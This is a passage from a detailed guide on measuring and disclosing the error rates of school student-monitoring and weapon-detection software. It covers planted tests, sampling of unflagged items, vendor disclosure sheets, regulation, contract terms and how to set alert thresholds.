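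In live use during the 2022–23 school year, the system scanned 97.5 million pieces of text, sent 187,500 to reviewers and passed more than 22,000 on to schools, according to Cambium Learning Group's *#CambiumImpact*. Reviewers therefore judged about 12 percent of the flagged items to be real, or some 226 per million pieces of text scanned, nearly double the estimate. Reviewers may have used broader criteria, or one answer may have produced several pieces, but the estimate may also have been too low.

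The company's one independent check on its software is that people who score essays by hand also report anything alarming. Cambium Learning Group explains that people are reading fewer and fewer answers because its clients are moving to automated essay scoring.

People still have to judge what counts as a miss, even with more recent models. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three large language models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis and flagged 16.2, 12.0 and 10.7 percent of them. They agreed on all but 204 items, which is a good result, but agreement alone can't show whether the model that flagged the most was raising false alarms or the one that flagged the fewest was missing crises. A smaller model from the same project, designed to run on an organization's own computers, reached a sensitivity of 92 percent, so it would still miss about one crisis in twelve.

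### Planting test cases

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to create test cases with known answers and see which ones the system finds. For example, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, recruited 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to sit a mock exam under Proctorio, software that watches test-takers and scores how suspicious they look. Six students agreed to cheat. Five others took the test honestly but acted nervously, so that the researchers could see whether the software would wrongly flag them. The remaining 19 behaved normally.

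Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters and none of the honest students. Staff then reviewed the recordings without knowing what each student had been told to do. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

The researchers next tried to find out why the software had failed. Knowing who the cheaters were, they adjusted Proctorio's settings to try to push each one into the most suspicious fifth of the group, which another Dutch university recommends checking by hand. No settings worked for three of the six, because the data Proctorio had collected on them was not enough to expose them. Stricter settings pushed two others into the top fifth, but the human reviewers had cleared both.

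The human review could have been stronger. Only one person reviewed each recording, watching all of it if the software's suspicion score was above 30 percent but only spot-checking it if the score was 20 percent or lower. Reviewers therefore looked least closely at the low-scoring recordings, where the software's misses would be. They also found full recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking through the highlights.

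Bergmans and colleagues concluded that Proctorio's sensitivity is "very close to zero". Six cases are too few to establish that, because software that catches 39 percent of cheaters would still miss all six about one time in twenty. The cheaters were also unusually skilled, chose similar methods and could plan together. A Proctorio spokesperson pointed the technology site Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples and students from more disciplines. The result is weak evidence of how often Proctorio catches ordinary cheating, and no evidence about software that looks for suicide risk. The design is still worth copying: a known answer for every case, harmless decoys, reviewers who do not know which is which, and a second round to find the cause of each failure.

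A school can run a similar test with dummy student accounts. The British *Summary of proposed changes for the 2026 Filtering and Monitoring definitions* calls for such tests to cover mobile devices and installed apps as well as browsers, and notes that results can depend on how the school has configured a device. The vendor's reviewers and the school's staff should not know which messages are tests, or the test will measure only the software. But somebody with authority must know and be ready to answer the phone, because some vendors call the police when they cannot reach a school. If the system finds 54 of 60 planted concerns, its sensitivity on them is 90 percent, with a confidence interval of about 80 to 95 percent.

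That figure applies only to the kinds of message the testers wrote. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four chatbot models on conversations with family caregivers. On average the models recognized 36.9 percent of direct statements about suicide but only 13.8 percent of indirect signs. Newer models have replaced those four, so the percentages are out of date, but a similar gap would badly distort a school's test, because people writing test messages tend to write blunt ones. It is better to adapt the wording of past cases, including those the software missed, with names and details changed.

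### Sampling items that produced no alert

Planted cases show how the system handles messages that testers can imagine. To find out which real messages it misses, somebody has to read messages that it did not flag.

Suppose a district draws 2,000 items at random from 200,000 that produced no alert, and staff find no real concern in any of them. If a proportion *p* of the unflagged items were misses, the chance of drawing 2,000 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15 percent. So the district can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 0.15 percent, which still allows for about 300 missed student messages among the 200,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate at roughly 3 ÷ *n* when a sample of *n* items contains no misses.

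Staff would have to read about 30,000 items to bring the bound down to 20. Real concerns are so rare that a small random sample will nearly always contain none, however good or bad the software is. In the earlier example, where the software missed five concerns in a million items, a sample of 2,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

Staff can use the software's scores to get around this problem. If higher scores do go with real concerns, misses should be most common just below the threshold, so staff should do most of their reading there. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 items scored in that band, and staff read 1,500 of them and find six real concerns. Each item they read represents about 2.7 items in the band (4,000 ÷ 1,500), so they can estimate 16 misses there. The district learns far more from this sample than it did from 2,000 random items, and staff can help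 the six students they found.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this design to check a model that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The researchers sampled heavily from reports the model scored between 0.30 and 0.95, took only 25 from below 0.30, and weighted each result by how many reports it represented. They found one missed pregnancy, which counted as 4.9 after weighting.

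Reading items near the threshold cannot rule out misses with much lower scores. A message in a language the model does not understand, for example, may score near zero. Schools should therefore keep a small random sample and acknowledge how little it can rule out. If staff draw their remaining 500 items at random from the other 196,000 and find no misses, there could still be nearly 1,200 among them by the rule of three.

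The fullest recent example, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), combines both kinds of sample. It audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that uses a separate classifier to detect signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The researchers ran a language model over every conversation four times, and clinicians read the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed.

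Ash itself had given the user crisis resources in 77 of those 80 cases, so the researchers count only three as failures of the whole system. The figure of 80 is more relevant to a school, because monitoring software doesn't converse with students and so can't give them crisis resources when it misses a message.

They then checked their method. Of 318 conversations that the language model had flagged only once or twice in four runs, just under its final threshold, none was a failure of the whole system. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing either program's decisions. Six contained a real concern. The language model had flagged all six, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be from 54 to 100 percent. Ash had offered help in all six, so the random sample contained no failures, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5 percent.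 At that rate, 20,000 conversations would contain 100 failures, compared with the three that clinicians found.

Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and all the users had agreed to share their data. One in a hundred conversations contained a real concern, a far higher rate than a school would see, so 600 conversations were enough to find a few. Even so, the clinicians struggled to keep up. At first they read anything the language model had flagged in at least one of four runs, but there were so many false positives that the researchers raised the threshold to three.

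If a school has an AI model do all the reading, a low base rate distorts this count too. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a false positive rate of 0.1 percent roughly doubles the estimate when one item in 1,000 is a real case. Misses in school monitoring are much rarer than that, so nearly all the "misses" such a model reported would be false. An AI model can sort the sample, but a person has to confirm each case before the school counts it as a miss.

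Sampling would require staff to read private messages by students who had done nothing to set off an alert, a drawback the statistics don't measure. This is another reason to read fewer items, choose them well, and hide names until a reader finds something that needs action.

### Looking back after an incident

The most direct way to trace a real case to one of the four causes is to work backwards from a suicide attempt or an assault. The school can check whether the student wrote or searched for anything relevant on a monitored account in the weeks before and, if so, what score the software gave it. If the score was above the threshold, the school can check whether a vendor reviewer dismissed it and, if not, whether anyone at the school opened the alert.

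Some vendors delete material after 30 days if they judged it harmless, so the school's first step is to promptly ask the vendor to preserve everything it holds on the student.

Hindsight is the main difficulty. Once staff know that a student attempted suicide, an ordinary gloomy message from the previous month can look like an obvious warning. One safeguard, borrowed from the Twente experiment, is to mix the student's messages with anonymous ones from other students and give them to a colleague who does not know who wrote which. If the colleague would not have raised a concern, it is unfair to expect the software to have done so. If the student left no sign in anything the software could read, the software did not misjudge anything, but the school has learned about the limits of its coverage.

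Serious incidents are also too rare to give a reliable detection rate. A district with two a year could go a decade without knowing whether its system catches a fifth of them or half. Milder cases, and those where nothing happened in the end, never prompt a review.

### Comparing alerts with what people noticed

Teachers, counselors and classmates find out about students in trouble without any software. A school can compare the real concerns they report with the monitoring system's alerts and count how many the system missed.

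Suppose staff and students brought 50 real concerns to the safeguarding lead in a year, independently of the monitoring system, and monitoring had raised an alert about 10 of them. The system's estimated sensitivity is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent. Suppose also that monitoring found 30 real concerns that nobody had reported.

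| | People reported it | Nobody reported it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring found it** | 10 | 30 |
| **Monitoring missed it** | 40 | Unknown |

If monitoring finds 20 percent of all concerns, its 40 correct detections imply a total of about 200. The school knows of 80 of these through the software or an adult. The remaining 120 belong in the empty cell, which is for students in trouble whom neither the software nor any adult has noticed. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

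The estimate depends on the two sources being independent, and in schools they often are not. A teacher who hears about an alert may start watching the student and then report a concern. If five of the 10 shared cases arose this way, only 45 reports were independent and monitoring found five of those, so its sensitivity is about 11 percent rather than 20. Even without contact between the sources, the overlap will be too large if both tend to notice the same students, such as those who talk and write openly about their distress. In either case, the school overestimates sensitivity and underestimates the number of students whom everyone missed.

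Dependence can also be negative. Students who confide in a counselor may feel less need to write about their troubles online, and those who write about them may be the ones who would never approach an adult. The overlap between reports and alerts is then too small, which makes the software look worse than it is. A school can reduce the error from reports prompted by alerts if it records the date and origin of every report and leaves out any that followed an alert. For other kinds of dependence, it can do little except state the probable direction of the error.

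A more cautious calculation does not assume independence. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) proposes it for companies that moderate online content, using confirmed reports from outside the system as a minimum count of misses. If *T* is the number of correct detections and *C* the number of confirmed concerns that the system missed, sensitivity can be no higher than *T* ÷ (*T* + *C*), which here is 40 ÷ (40 + 40), or 50 percent. Any further misses would lower this ceiling. The ceiling is valid only if *T* includes every correct detection within the scope being measured, so a school evaluating two monitoring products together must count the correct alerts from both.

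A school should also find out how many of the 40 missed concerns the software could have caught. If 25 of them left no trace on a school account or device, the software could have caught only 25 of the original 50, and it found 10 of those, or 40 percent. Parents can use the overall rate of 20 percent to judge how far they can rely on monitoring to notice a child in trouble, and the school can use the 40 percent to decide whether to complain to the vendor.

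All of this depends on someone recording the missed detections. Sown to Grow, whose software asks students to reflect on how they are feeling, introduced a form for this in January 2026. Teachers and administrators can use it to submit slang, abbreviations or phrases that should have produced an alert (*Report missing concerning language*, 2026). The company reminds teachers that filling in the form does not notify anyone at their school, so they still have to report the student separately.

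## What vendors should disclose

Until a school is running a monitoring system, it can do little to classify the system's alerts, plant test messages or sample what the software ignored. Even then, the vendor may be the only one with the scores, the items that reviewers dismissed and the results from other schools. The simplest remedy is to send every bidder the same disclosure sheet and count a blank entry against the bidder.

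### What to ask for, and why

The sheet should start with precision and sensitivity, side by side, for each risk category. A combined figure could look good even if the system missed half of all disclosures of abuse. Schools also need the figures by age group and language, because a seven-year-old doesn't describe fear the way a 17-year-old does, and a model trained mainly on English may do badly in Polish. The vendor should give counts as well as percentages, since some of these groups will be small.

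The vendor should report precision from live use, not a trial. For sensitivity, it should say who wrote the test messages, who labeled them, what instructions the labelers had and how often two of them agreed. If the vendor's own staff labeled the messages after seeing the software's output, they may have deferred to it. The vendor should also confirm that its developers did not train or tune the model on the test messages.

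Vendors that employ reviewers should report results before and after human review. The difference shows how many false positives the reviewers remove and how many real concerns they wrongly dismiss. A school whose contract covers review only in the daytime also needs the "before" figures, because those apply to the alerts it receives on nights and weekends.

These results apply only to the settings used in testing, so the sheet should list the default thresholds and name who can change them. If a salesperson quotes figures from a sensitive setting and an installer then chooses a stricter one, those figures will not apply to the system the school uses.

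A school should ask how the reviewers are trained, what hours they work, how many items each one judges in an hour, and how quickly they respond. The response times should come from records and include the slow cases, because the median can be five minutes even when one urgent alert in twenty takes two hours.

Vendors should give schools a plain list of the devices, apps, languages and kinds of media that the system can't read. The list should also include which cameras run the detection software, so that a school knows this before a shooting. At Antioch High School, only about a quarter of the cameras ran it, according to Omnilert.

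The sheet should also explain how the vendor corrects errors and any copies of them. O'Daffer and colleagues found that four of the 14 companies they studied calculate a "wellness" or "risk" score for individual students, and six offer a platform for parents. If a principal dismisses an alert about a short story but the alert still counts toward the student's score, the school has corrected only part of the mistake.

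Finally, the vendor should promise to announce model updates. A new model scores messages differently, so the old error rates no longer apply, even if the dashboard looks the same.

### A completed sheet

The entries below are for an invented product, Tarnbrook Alert, version 4, at its default settings. The vendor tested the software and its reviewers on 800 messages containing known concerns. It took the precision figures from live alerts at 60 schools between January and March 2026.

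| Risk category | Known concerns | Software found | Reached the school | Precision before review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 400 | 352 (88%) | 332 (83%) | 9% | 52% |
| Violence toward others | 250 | 200 (80%) | 185 (74%) | 4% | 31% |
| Abuse or neglect at home | 150 | 90 (60%) | 84 (56%) | 6% | 38% |

| Other items | Tarnbrook's entry |
|---|---|
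| Results by language | English: 550 of 700 concerns reached the school (79%). Spanish: 51 of 100 (51%). Other languages: not tested. |
| Results by age | Under 11: 44 of 80 (55%). Ages 11–14: 277 of 360 (77%). Ages 15–18: 280 of 360 (78%). |
| Test data and labels | 500 messages adapted from past cases and 300 written by teenagers. Two outside school counselors labeled each one and agreed on 91%; a third settled the rest. Developers had no access to the messages. |
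| Thresholds | Alert at a score of 70 out of 100. Our support team changes this only when two named members of school staff ask in writing. We log every change. |
| Reviewers | 40 hours' training, then a supervised month. On duty at all hours. Median time to pass on an urgent alert: 6 minutes. Slowest 5%: over 14 minutes by day and over 35 at night. |
| Coverage gaps | No personal phones, voice messages or images. On tablets, the browser only. |
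| Corrections | We remove a false alert from the student's record and score within 5 working days, and explain a reported miss within 10. |
| Model updates | 30 days' notice, with results for the old and new versions on the same messages. |

In all, 601 of the 800 concerns reached a school, or 75 percent. A brochure would print that overall rate, which would badly mislead a bilingual elementary school. The test included only 100 Spanish messages, so the true rate for Spanish could be anywhere from about 41 to 61 percent, but even 61 percent is well below the rate for English. The school might still choose Tarnbrook, perhaps because rivals haven't tested Spanish at all, but it would know to rely more on Spanish-speaking staff.

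A vendor can also fill in every line of the sheet and reveal nothing, because answers like those in the middle column below are as easy to give about a bad system as a good one.

| The school's question | Vague answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is it? | "Our advanced AI is 99.9% accurate." | "332 of 400 known self-harm concerns reached the school, and 52% of the self-harm alerts that schools received were real." |
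| Do your reviewers ever dismiss a real concern? | "Our experts make sure you see only what matters." | "In the test they dismissed 41 of the 642 concerns the software had found. Each month we re-read 500 dismissed items and call the school about any we should have sent." |
| Will you tell us when the model changes? | "We never stop improving." | "Version 5 replaces version 4 on August 3. On the same test it finds 21 more concerns overall but four fewer disclosures of abuse." |

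### What "100% of the time" leaves out

Omnilert has said that its system "works 100% of the time". To check such a claim, a school would first have to know what "works" means. If it means that the software keeps running, the claim could be true even at Antioch. If it means that the software recognizes any gun in clear view of a connected camera, Antioch might not be a counterexample, because Omnilert says the pistol was not visible. If it means that the software detects any gun that someone brings into a school, the claim is false, because the software missed the pistol at Antioch.

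Vendors should also disclose how many trials support a detection claim. If software detected a pistol in all 60 staged tests, the rule of three implies that it could still miss up to about 5 percent of pistols under the same conditions. It could miss more in a dim corridor or at a greater distance.

A school can't judge how often software raises false alarms from its detection rate, even a true rate of 100 percent, because software that raised an alert for every umbrella, phone and bag of chips could also catch every gun. A usable version of the claim might read: "In 300 staged trials on 20 cameras at a customer's school, with a pistol in view for at least two seconds at up to 10 meters, the software detected the pistol in 279. Over the next month, those cameras raised 14 false alerts." A school could compare these figures with another company's or repeat the test in its own cafeteria.

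### What vendors publish now

Vendors publish little about how their monitoring works. In the peer-reviewed study by O'Daffer and colleagues, 10 of the 14 American companies (71 percent) said on their websites that they use AI to flag student activity, and six (43 percent) said they have human review teams. The other four companies described their flagging as automated without making clear how it worked. Sergeant Laboratories had so little on its website that the researchers contacted it several times, and it eventually declined to tell them more.

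Advertising can't show how well the products work, and a contract may contain details that a website leaves out. O'Daffer and colleagues studied vendors' websites partly because school administrators see them when buying. They concluded that schools lack the research and reliable metrics to judge whether the products deserve public money.

British schools have a better starting point because the UK Safer Internet Centre publishes a standard checklist, *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, and posts monitoring providers' completed forms on its website. Two recent examples are Smoothwall's response, dated March 11, 2026, and NetSupport's response for NetSupport DNA, dated October 1, 2025.

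| | Smoothwall Monitor | NetSupport DNA |
|---|---|---|
| How it rates risk | AI first, then a human reviewer | Matches against keyword libraries, graded by software |
| Images | Reviewers may spot them in screenshots; an optional scan covers the school's online storage | No image analysis |
| Personal devices | Only activity in a school Chrome account | Only traffic that passes through the school's network |
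| Turning monitoring off | Smoothwall must approve scheduled pauses | The school can do it |
| Logged actions | Adding and removing users | Changes to users, devices and settings, and deletion of false positives |
| Where the data sits | Smoothwall's servers, for 15 months | The school's own servers, for as long as it decides |

Smoothwall admits that it struggles to monitor mobile apps directly, because phone operating systems isolate apps from one another. It also says that its moderators are not trained safeguarders "per se", though all are employees with background checks and access to counselors. Smoothwall belongs to a group called Qoria, which also owns the American brand Linewize. O'Daffer and colleagues were unsure how alerts were generated at four companies, including Linewize. The documents are two years apart and come from different countries, but a company seems to explain more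 on a form that asks direct questions than on a website it designs itself.

Smoothwall's declaration contains no error rates. The company says its moderators are there "to make sure you don't see false positives", and that automation removes harmless captures before the moderators look. Either step could discard a real concern, and Smoothwall doesn't say how often that happens or how it checks. It promises an immediate phone call at any hour if it suspects a risk to life, but gives no record of how quickly it has made such calls. It adjusts alert thresholds by age group without disclosing their values. It offers full support for English and Spanish, plus "a number of keywords from many commonly-used languages". A school with Romanian-speaking pupils can't tell from this whether the software would detect concerning messages in Romanian.

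The company also reports a significant rise in risk signals from AI chatbots, which led it to change its detection and moderation. That was probably sensible, but the declaration doesn't give the date of the changes or their effect on false positives or missed detections.

For one category after another, NetSupport answers that a "contextual intelligence-based risk indexing tool" grades each match. This description names the method but gives schools no way to judge the grades. The audit log is more promising, because schools can search and export the record of every false positive that staff delete. Dividing those deletions by the total number of alerts would give a rough share of false positives, provided staff delete every false positive and nothing else.

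The figures are missing mostly because the form has no question about error rates. Providers rate themselves green on an item if they can confirm that the service fully meets it, and amber if they can't. A provider with a list of words about suicide could therefore rate itself green on suicide, whether the list catches nine in ten messages about suicide or one in ten. The Centre could fix this by adding boxes for precision and sensitivity to each risk category, with "not tested" as a permitted answer.

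The EDDS Institute, in written evidence to the UK Parliament, makes the same complaint about school technology in general. Drawing on its audits of ten platforms, it argues that current assurance relies on documents and does not test whether products operate safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits instead, and as an auditor it has an interest in recommending them, but the two declarations support its criticism.

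### What the rules require

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards for generative AI products in schools and colleges. A January 2026 update added sections on mental health, manipulation, and cognitive and emotional development. Products that students use, such as AI tutors, should record prompts and responses, analyze performance metrics, and alert staff when a student seeks harmful content or discloses a possible safeguarding problem. The supplier should confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before the product goes live and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time.

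Other parts of the standards cover much of the disclosure sheet. According to the Department for Education, suppliers should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", test new versions before release, run a formal complaints process and publish a protocol for mental health crises. But the standards don't require anyone to publish an error rate, and they don't set an acceptable one. Products should detect signs of distress that include "negative emotional cues" and spikes in night-time use, and many students revising late for an exam will show both. A chatbot that alerted the safeguarding lead about all of them could meet the detection standard while burdening the lead with false alarms.

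The standards are guidance and are aimed at generative AI products. They don't neatly cover software that scans email in the background and uses a language model only to score it, because students don't interact with that software. A school can still quote the standards to any vendor. An AI tutor that meets them is itself a monitoring system and needs its own disclosure sheet.

On November 10, 2026, the department published plans to certify educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself, covering products such as filtering tools and pupil record systems, and that ministers may make it compulsory if too few companies join. Companies would have to design products to minimize the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026). These proposals are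 still under consultation, so schools cannot yet ask to see a certificate.

A certificate would help most if the assessors ran the products on their own test messages. Vendors' claims seem a poor substitute. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-backed pilot on the educational impact of such products found most companies' claims "impossible to substantiate". Buyers should also check what an existing badge covers, because a product that is good at blocking websites may be bad at noticing a suicidal message. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits filtering systems, but *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* (Powell) reproduces the Centre's warning that this accreditation does not extend to monitoring.

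The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring the disclosure sheet, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires the provider of such a system to declare its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also cover the system's intended purpose, known circumstances that could affect its accuracy, human oversight measures and any maintenance, including software updates. Where appropriate, they must include its performance for specific groups of people and information about the test data. The instructions go to the organization that uses the system, so a school would receive the figures but the public might not.

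Most safety monitoring appears to fall outside these rules. The Act's high-risk category for education lists four uses: deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behavior by students during tests. It therefore covers software that watches for cheating in an exam, but software that scans students' messages for signs of suicide is not high-risk unless another category applies. For example, systems that identify people remotely by their faces are generally high-risk, but a camera that looks only for guns does not identify anyone. The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons.

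Under the 2024 text, the duties for these high-risk uses were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a school should check the current text before telling an exam-proctoring company that the duties already bind it. The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2, 2025. The dates matter less for ordinary safety monitoring, because a school in the EU will probably have to get its figures through the contract anyway.

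American schools can get some help from consumer protection law. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceived customers by claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The complaint cited an October 2022 case in which a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student.

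Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect. It also required Evolv to let certain school customers cancel their contracts, which was valuable to schools that had signed up for several years.

The case makes it riskier for vendors to advertise detection rates they can't support, but it doesn't require them to measure anything. A cautious company could respond by replacing its numbers with vague descriptions. Schools are therefore better off getting specific claims in writing, which they can test and a regulator can hold the vendor to.

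### Vendors' reasons for withholding figures

An error rate shows how well a product works without revealing how to build it. Vendors can give several reasons for withholding error rates, including that they are trade secrets, but that term better fits a model's weights or a carefully built keyword list. Some companies already publish such results, including the developers of the test-scanning software and the chatbot Ash.

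A better commercial objection is that disclosure would hurt honest vendors. A company that tests its product on subtle, indirect messages will report lower sensitivity than a rival that uses blunt ones, and a hurried buyer will pick the rival. If an independent body tested every product on the same secret set of messages, no company could gain by choosing easy ones. Until someone builds that test, a group of schools could run a few hundred of their own messages through each bidder's system.

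Vendors can also argue that disclosure would help students evade the software, and for some details this is true. A student who knows the keyword list can avoid the words on it, and a map of the cameras that run gun detection would be useful to someone planning an attack. Percentages reveal much less. Knowing that a system catches 83 percent of self-harm messages doesn't help anyone write one that it misses, and a student who wants privacy can already use a personal phone. Results by language are a harder case, because a student who learned that the software does badly in Spanish could switch to Spanish. The vendor can give sensitive details to the school in confidence and let the school publish totals. For example, parents could learn what share of cameras have gun detection without learning which ones.

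The most serious objection to disclosure is that results depend on local settings and students. Precision varies with the local base rate, so a single figure such as 52 percent would be wrong for many of a vendor's customers. The vendor can instead publish the range across its customers, and it can report sensitivity on a fixed set of messages at each of its standard settings. For Smoothwall, that would mean one set of results for each age-group setting.

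Some vendors also can't see what happens at their customers' schools. NetSupport DNA keeps all its data on the school's own servers, which is good for privacy but means NetSupport can't count false positives unless schools send it their totals. It could still test the software on its own computers. If a vendor says it has no figures, a school should ask whether it has ever run a test. A vendor that can't measure its errors has no basis for claiming that they are rare, and a tally of lives saved doesn't show how often the software is wrong.

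### Contract terms that secure the figures

A completed sheet is only a sales document until it becomes part of the contract. The school can attach it as a schedule and have the vendor warrant that it is accurate on the day of signing. The vendor should then update it every year, and whenever the model changes. A clause on updates might read:

> The supplier will give the school 30 days' written notice of any change to the model, keyword lists or default thresholds. The notice will include results for the old and new versions on the same test messages. If an urgent safety fix makes this impossible, the supplier will provide the results within five working days of the change.

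The school also needs data for its own counts. The contract should let the school export every alert with its score, category, times and outcome, and plant test messages without breaching the terms of use. It should also name the vendor's manager whom the school will tell about the tests.

How long to keep dismissed items is harder to settle. Deleting them after 30 days destroys evidence, but a vendor that kept everything for a year would build up a large store of harmless private messages by children. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could keep a small random sample with names removed, let the school's safeguarding lead or an outside auditor read it each term, and delete it afterward. The contract should also require the vendor to preserve everything it holds on a student as soon as the school reports a serious incident.

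A guaranteed minimum is enforceable only if the test is large enough. Suppose a vendor promises 80 percent sensitivity, and the software finds 45 of 60 planted concerns, or 75 percent. A system that met the promise would score that low or lower about one time in five, so the vendor could reasonably blame chance. If the software found 150 of 200, the same percentage, a system that met the promise would do that badly only about one time in twenty. The contract should therefore specify the number of test messages, who writes them and how large a shortfall counts as a breach.

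Remedies should match the failure. A partial refund may be enough for slow responses to urgent alerts. If sensitivity falls below the agreed minimum and the vendor can't restore it within a set time, the school should be able to leave the contract without paying for the remaining years. Evolv's customers got a comparable option only after a federal regulator stepped in.

The school should also remove any contract term that stops it from publishing its own alert totals and error rates. Otherwise, the next school that considers the product will have to rely on the vendor's marketing.

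A small school buying alone may have little power to insist on any of this. But 13 of the 14 companies in O'Daffer and colleagues' study did not list prices on their websites, which suggests there is room to negotiate, and districts that buy as a group, or an academy trust buying for its schools, can ask for more. If a vendor refuses every term, the school can still ask for a one-year contract and a trial with planted messages before it renews.

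## Setting thresholds and escalation steps

A vendor's disclosure sheet lists the default threshold, but the school still has to decide whether that threshold is right. That depends on how harmful false positives and missed detections are, what adults do after an alert, and how many alerts they have time to read.

### The basic rule

Suppose a message has a probability *p* of revealing a real concern. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a missed detection C_FN. If the system raises an alert, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it raises none, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. An alert is the better choice when

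*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version and notes that the costs can be something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. Only the ratio between the costs matters, so setting a threshold doesn't require putting a price on a child's life, but someone still has to decide how many unneeded counselor reviews are acceptable to avoid one miss.

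Each escalation step needs its own threshold. If a school judges missing a serious message to be 99 times as bad as having a counselor check a harmless one, the threshold for telling the counselor is a 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 percent, chance that the message is serious. Sending police to a child's home by mistake is far worse than an unneeded check by a counselor. If it is a quarter as bad as a miss, the threshold for calling the police is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 20 percent. A message with a 5 percent chance of being serious should therefore go to the counselor but not to the police.

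With a 1 percent threshold, an alert gets through if it has at least a 1 percent chance of being correct. Most alerts will have a higher chance than that, so fewer than 99 in 100 should be false.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a true probability, and a score of 90 out of 100 rarely means a 90 percent chance that a concern is real. Suppose a vendor trained its model on messages of which half were real concerns, and a school uses it where only one message in 10,000 is. Elkan gives a correction for probabilities when the base rate changes. Even if the model's scores were accurate on the training messages, a score of 90 would mean a probability of about one in 1,100 at the school. A message would have to score above 99 to have a 1 percent chance of being a real concern.

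Scores that are inaccurate as probabilities can still rank messages in roughly the right order. In that case, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment, which a school can do with its outcome codes. If staff have closed 400 alerts that scored between 70 and 75, and four were real, an alert in that band has about a 1 percent chance of being real. With only four real cases, though, the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent.

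People also disagree about how bad each error is. If a miss is only 19 times as bad as an unneeded look, the counselor's threshold rises from 1 to 5 percent. If a mistaken police visit is half as bad as a miss, the police threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. Data can't settle these ratios, and the students who bear most of the false positives have no say in them. The school board should set them in public instead of leaving them to whoever installs the software.

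The harm attributed to a miss should include only what acting on the alert would have prevented. If a counselor is already with the student, police might prevent half of the remaining harm, and the police threshold would again rise to 33 percent. If the school has no counselor to send, an alert may prevent very little. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a RAND report on school surveillance, made this point in an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation carried by Newsday. Without enough counselors, he said, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

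### How many alerts staff can read

Suppose a safeguarding lead has two hours a day for alerts and each takes ten minutes, which allows twelve alerts a day, or 60 a week. The district in the earlier example received 93 a week after vendor review, including 43 of its 50 real concerns. If the lead reads alerts in the order they arrive and never gets to the last third, the lead will read about 28 of those 43. The software and its reviewers still have a sensitivity of 86 percent, but the lead sees only about 55 percent of the real concerns.

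If the school raises the threshold until only 60 alerts arrive, 40 of them real, the system's missed detections rise by three. But the lead sees 12 more of the students who are in trouble each week. Leaving the threshold unchanged and sorting the queue by score would work about as well, as long as the scores are in roughly the right order.

If the lead reads every alert in the order it arrives, the backlog grows by 33 alerts a week, and after six weeks a new alert waits more than three weeks to be read. Without the vendor's reviewers, the district would receive 1,045 alerts a week, which would take 35 hours of reading each school day.

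Twelve alerts a day is a maximum, and the school should aim lower because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they came at random and averaged twelve a day, the lead would get more than twelve on about two days in five. With an average of nine, that would happen on about one day in eight. The ten minutes also cover only the first look at each alert, and a single student in crisis can take up the whole afternoon.

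A school should compare this limit with the threshold it got from the formula. At a threshold of 1 percent, one in every hundred of the weakest alerts is a real concern, so finding one more student takes nearly 17 hours of reading. If the board thinks this is worthwhile, it should pay for the hours. If it won't pay for them, it has in effect chosen a higher threshold.

### Severity levels in current products

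Most vendors sort alerts into levels, and the level determines whether anyone's phone rings.

| Product | Levels | Usual notice | Reason for a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothwall Monitor | 1 to 5 | Email for almost every event | Some higher-level events; at once for a suspected risk to life |
| Lightspeed Alert | Low, medium, high, imminent | Automatic email, plus a reviewer's summary for "high" | Imminent threat |
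| GoGuardian Beacon | Suicide research, help and support, self-harm, suicide ideation, active planning | Email | Active planning, if the school has the 24-hour service |
| Gaggle | Non-urgent, urgent | Email | Immediate threat to someone |

In its response to *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools*, Smoothwall says that a school can apply different age-group settings to different groups of students. Each member of the safeguarding staff can also choose which groups to be notified about, and at what severity.

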